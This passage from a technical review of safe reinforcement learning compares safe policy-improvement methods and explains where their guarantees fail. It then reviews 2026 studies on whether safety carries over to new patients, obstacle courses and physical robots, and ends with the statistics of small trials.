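The comparison included three other methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) learns directly in production. SPiDR trains in simulation with its penalty for disagreement and deploys every policy without testing it. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), from 2015, is the most similar to Dejavu. It also tests candidates on reweighted recordings, but it fixes the number of runs in advance. HCPI used 64 production runs to train each candidate and 256 to test it. Its error level of 0.075 applies to each test separately, so its guarantee weakens with every further test.

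CPO earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that broke the cost limit. The other three methods kept to their safety requirements, and Dejavu earned the most reward among them. HCPI hardly improved on its initial policy. The gap between Dejavu and HCPI doesn't show how much better Dejavu's test is, because their candidate policies differed too. HCPI trained each candidate on 64 production runs, while Dejavu had about four million simulated steps.

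SPiDR used no production data in the main comparison, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty with production trials that they didn't count. Dejavu needed no such tuning but used an average of 9.6 million production steps on the half-cheetah, or about eleven days of continuous operation for a robot making ten decisions per second. Twenty seeds are too few to confirm the 10% limit, because a method with a 20% failure rate would still fail on two or fewer of them about a fifth of the time.

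### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the weights never reach their cap. When they do, the cap lowers the estimated cost, which makes the candidate more likely to be promoted. In the braking example, the runs with two late brakings in a row contain the most information about the candidate. They have a weight of 6.25, which a cap of 2.7 would cut by more than half.

The average weight after capping shows the problem: it should be exactly 1 if the cap has no effect, but it was below 1 in all three benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the theoretical maximum cost that capping could hide if the average weight were the same at every step.

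| Benchmark | Average weight after capping | Cost limit | Largest hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.80 | 5 | 20 |
| Point robot | 0.92 | 8 | 8 |
| Frozen lake | 0.98 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

These are worst cases, in which all the lost weight belongs to steps with the maximum cost. Separate evaluations of the deployed policies suggest the real error was much smaller. But the proof doesn't strictly cover the published experiments, and a user who can't run such evaluations would have to raise the cap and collect more data.

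The recordings must also describe the environment in which the candidate will act. If the brakes wear out or the road freezes after the test, the estimate no longer applies. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics as a limitation, along with systems that run continuously without resets. The proof requires independent runs from a fixed distribution of starting states. Three hundred runs on one dry afternoon provide little more information about wet roads than a single run.

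The candidate must also be independent of the test data, which are recordings from the current baseline. A candidate trained or selected with these recordings could exploit chance patterns in them. Using the recordings to correct the simulator and then training the next candidate in it also breaks this independence.

Finally, the first baseline has to be safe. Its own production runs can confirm this, but only after it has run without a certificate. In the half-cheetah and point-robot benchmarks, the baseline ran 256 times before the first candidate was tested.

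## Evidence on transfer to new environments

A policy can stay within its cost budget throughout training and still exceed it with a new patient, in a new room or on a real robot. Four studies from 2026 measured how well safety carried over, though none tested the methods described so far. The first trained eight standard constrained algorithms, each on a single simulated patient. Two navigation studies used reinforcement learning with an added safety mechanism, and the fourth used large pretrained models that imitate demonstrations.

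### Unfamiliar patients

People with diabetes try to keep their blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Insulin lowers it, but the same dose works much more strongly in some people than in others. Suppose two people with a level of 160 each take two units. If each unit lowers the first person's level by 30 and the second person's by 60, the first person drops to a healthy 100 and the second to a dangerous 40. A program that recommends doses can't observe a person's sensitivity to insulin, so this sensitivity is a hidden parameter, like the width of a car.

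In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a simulator in which an agent recommends insulin doses and meals to patients who don't always comply. It covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. For each of these nine groups, they used eight safe algorithms to train policies on one patient in one-day episodes. They then tested the policies on nine unseen patients for seven days without further training.

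On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range more than 80% of the time, with a clinical risk index below 5. On the unseen patients, all seven missed both targets. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74% and 78%. A drop of 10 points means another 2.4 hours a day outside the range. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both groups of patients.

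This is probably because a policy trained on one patient isn't trained to estimate how sensitive a new patient is. The experiment therefore measures what happens without a varied set of simulators, but it doesn't show how much training on many patients would narrow the gap.

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter to the finished policies. The filter's dynamics model adapts to each patient by fitting a weighted sum of learned glucose curves to that patient's data. The filter predicts glucose for the policy's most likely doses, combined with each possible meal, and makes a recommendation less likely if the predicted level falls below 80 or rises too high. The lower limit is 10 above the clinical limit of 70, so if the model has at most a 5% chance of overestimating glucose by more than 10, an action that passes the check has at most a 5% chance of leading to a level below 70.

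This guarantee has gaps because the agent can still choose actions that fail the check, which keep some probability. The predictive check also does not run when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small prediction errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. Below 60, the filter blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates.

The table shows the effect on unseen patients. The last column gives the number of algorithms that met both targets. The figures before filtering were calculated from the published changes.

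| Condition | Average change in time in range | Algorithms with more time in range | Algorithms with steadier glucose | Both targets met: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 points | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 / 6 |
| Type 2 with pump | +7.8 points | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 / 5 |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.4 points | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 / 3 |

The filter raised the number of successful combinations from 2 to 14 out of 24. It couldn't correct PCPO's failures, because it mostly chooses among actions the policy already favours. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It overcorrected high glucose and then recommended food for the resulting low, so glucose swung back and forth. All these results come from simulation, and an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the filter's predictions.

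### Unfamiliar obstacle courses

A new environment can also have the same physics and differ only in its obstacles. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross an area 15 metres square. A fixed walking controller moves the legs, while the learned policy sets the speed and turning rate ten times per second. Before the robot carries out a command, a filter predicts whether the robot would still have room to stop. The filter checks the stopping path at 20 moments over four seconds against obstacles detected by a laser sensor. If there isn't enough room, the filter changes the command as little as possible.

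Training used five maps with round obstacles of equal size. The trained policy succeeded in 99.7% of runs on these maps with its filter on. The table shows success rates on three new maps, with 500 runs on each. SEA-Nav is an earlier method for four-legged robots, and SAC is the underlying algorithm without a filter.

| New map | What changed | SAFTER | SEA-Nav | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shift | more obstacles, start and goal swapped | 98.8% | 93.8% | 34.2% |
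| Medium shift | narrower passages | 88.6% | 50.6% | 20.8% |
| High shift | other obstacle sizes, a square obstacle, even tighter gaps | 61.4% | 0% | 17.4% |

Every other SAFTER run ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. The filter doesn't need to know the map, but it may still work better in some environments than others. Its safety theorem covers a simplified robot that the filter corrects continuously, and doesn't cover hidden obstacles, the time between corrections or errors by the walking controller. Tight gaps leave the least room for such errors.

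The policy also matters. Cinun and Hu trained four policies with the same filter but different learning rules. On the hardest map, the policies' failure rates ranged from 21% to 98%. The two worst policies learned as if the filter never changed their commands. The filter therefore did not ensure safety on its own, or it would have prevented the collisions under every policy.

On a real Unitree Go2 robot, SAFTER reached the goal in 22 of 30 trials on one course and 23 of 30 on another. The best comparison method reached it in 19 trials on the first course and 5 on the second. Only the second difference is too large to be easily explained by chance. The physical results include only success rates, so they don't show how many failures were collisions.

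Adding more moving robots also changes the layout. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained policies with three agents in simulation, then tested them with more agents in a space of the same size. The comparison methods became unsafe as agents were added, while a method that builds the safety constraint into its controller stayed safe.

### The same layout on a real robot

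In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulated TurtleBot3 among eight cylindrical obstacles, limiting the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. They then ran the policy 500 times on a real Clearpath Jackal, a different wheeled robot, in a laboratory that matched the simulated layout.

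| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Visited states that passed a safety check | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| The same, only in runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The share of states that passed the safety check hardly changed, but the collision rate rose almost fivefold. The check allows for a small error in each sensor reading and calculates the range of commands the policy could then give. A state passes if none of nine commands from that range leads to a collision before the next command. The check covers only the time until the next command, so a robot can pass it at almost every step and still crash at the end of the run.

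This explains how 99.2% of states can pass when 8% of runs end in a collision. In the runs that collide, 9% of states fail, compared with about 0.1% in the other 92% of runs. If all runs are about equally long, 0.8% of states fail overall. The measure is useful for comparing how policies respond to sensor error, but it is not a collision rate.

He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the difficulties of real operation, including sensor noise and delayed responses to commands. Their check allows for a limited amount of sensor noise, but it simulates ideal motion and so does not account for delays. The switch to a different robot may also have contributed. The real collision rate is fairly precise because it comes from 500 runs, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 11%. The simulated rate is less certain because each trained policy was tested on only ten pairs of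 start and goal positions.

### Success transfers better than safety

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared safety violations in simulation and reality. Its policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models to imitate simulated demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a safety rule. Depending on the policy, between 6% and 21% of successful simulated runs still broke a safety rule.

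For the comparison, three of these policies controlled a Franka arm in two tasks. One was to take an object from among crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything, and the other was to open a drawer while keeping its path clear. Both in simulation and on the physical arm, each policy attempted each task 30 times in a familiar scene and 30 times in a changed one (15 with the target's appearance changed and 15 with the objects moved). This gives twelve combinations of policy, task and condition.

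Across the twelve combinations, the correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for the violation rate. Physical violation rates ranged from 0% to 70%, and simulated rates from 0% to 40%, although all six simulated rates for the tableware task were zero. The low correlation is therefore not simply due to a lack of variation in the rates. The table adds up the violations of the three policies.

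| Task and scene | Violations in simulation | Violations on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Tableware, familiar | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Tableware, changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Drawer, familiar | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Drawer, changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

In the familiar scenes, the overall violation rates were fairly close, at 15% in simulation and 18% on the real arm. In the changed scenes, the rate fell to 11% in simulation but rose to 50% on the real arm. A designer relying on the simulator would have concluded that the changes did no harm.

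The published counts also show that the overall correlation of 0.09 combines a correlation of about 0.8 across the six familiar combinations with one of about −0.8 across the six changed ones. Six points are too few to establish either pattern, and even with all twelve, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6. A moderate correlation therefore remains possible, but the data don't support using simulated violation rates to predict physical ones.

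One plausible reason is that violations depend on finer details than success does. A gripper can brush against a cup and still pick up its target, but whether the cup topples depends on friction, balance and the exact point of contact. Another possible reason is that Peng and colleagues matched the scenes only approximately and had an operator judge the physical runs, while a program checked the simulated ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

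A low violation rate can also mean that the robot hardly did anything. In the changed version of the drawer task, the GR00T-based policy had the most violations of the three policies in simulation and the fewest in reality, but in 25 of its 30 physical runs it failed the task without a violation. Across all the simulated tasks, another policy's violation rate fell from 37% to 30% when the scenes changed. More than half of that drop occurred because the policy touched the objects in fewer runs.

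Other comparisons also suggest that simulators predict task performance more reliably than failures. In *H2RBench* (2026), which does not measure safety, the correlation between simulated and physical task performance was 0.97 for policies trained only on robot data and 0.89 for policies that also learned from human demonstrations. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), a study of disturbances that might make a navigating robot fail, simulation revealed only 67% of the failures that occurred on the physical robot. The published scores imply that about 95% of the failures seen in simulation recurred in reality, so simulated failures were a much more reliable guide to physical outcomes than simulated successes. Disturbances that made the robot fail sooner in simulation also tended to do so on the physical robot, with a correlation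 of 0.62.

### What small trials can show

Physical tests are slow, so many of them consist of 10 to 30 runs. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
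|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A robot with the Jackal's collision rate of 8% would complete 20 runs without a collision 19% of the time.

In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a policy trained without damage signals behaved unsafely in 15 of 20 trials on a real robot arm, for example by knocking over fragile objects. A policy trained with damage signals from the simulator did so in 3 of 20. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 20 trials, the second policy's true rate of unsafe behavior could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

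*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a smaller effect. A robot collided in none of 18 runs with its safety filter on and in 5 of 18 (27.8%) with it off. If the filter made no difference, all five collisions would occur in the unfiltered runs only about 2% of the time. This is good evidence that the filter helps, but the collision rate with the filter on could still be as high as 15%.

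The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use. Ten runs of one trained policy don't show how much the results might differ if the policy were trained again.

### How far the tests went beyond training

The table separates three kinds of change that call for different precautions: new values of a known parameter, new layouts, and effects that the simulator leaves out.

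| Study | Kind of change | What differed | Target | Distance from training | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVED, by Thananjeyan and colleagues | none | trained on the robot itself | physical | same task | 20 after training |
| CARL, by Zhang and colleagues | parameter values | pole length, car width, ball size, disabled joint | simulated | up to 3.1, 2 and 1.07 times the training maximum; a new joint | 10 seeds, mostly 10 episodes each |
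| Diabetes, by Kwon and colleagues | parameter values | patients' metabolism | simulated | nine new patients after training on one | 7 days per test |
| SAFTER, by Cinun and Hu | layout | obstacles and gaps | simulated | three increasingly different maps | 500 per map |
| SAFTER, by Cinun and Hu | layout and missing effects | new courses, real robot | physical | not measured | 30 per course |
| SPiDR, by As and colleagues | missing effects | real dynamics of two robots | physical | not measured | 5 policies, with 5 or 10 trials each |
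| Jackal, by He and colleagues | missing effects | sensor noise, delays, another robot | physical | same layout, other differences not measured | 500 |
| ManiGuard, by Peng and colleagues | missing effects, some new layouts | real contact, changed objects | physical | familiar scene, then new appearance or positions | 360 in total |

A designer can prepare for new values of a known parameter by varying it in training, but this was not done in the diabetes experiment. A new layout is easier to detect than a hidden parameter, because a laser sensor can detect a narrow gap even if no training map contained one. SAFTER's results show that detecting the gap doesn't ensure safe passage through it.

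If every simulator leaves out an effect, such as the delayed brakes in the earlier example, there is no way to measure how far that effect takes a test from the training conditions. The largest known departures from training in the table were all tested in simulation. Among the physical tests, only the Jackal study has enough runs in one setting to measure a collision rate of a few per cent with reasonable precision, and it used the same layout as in training.
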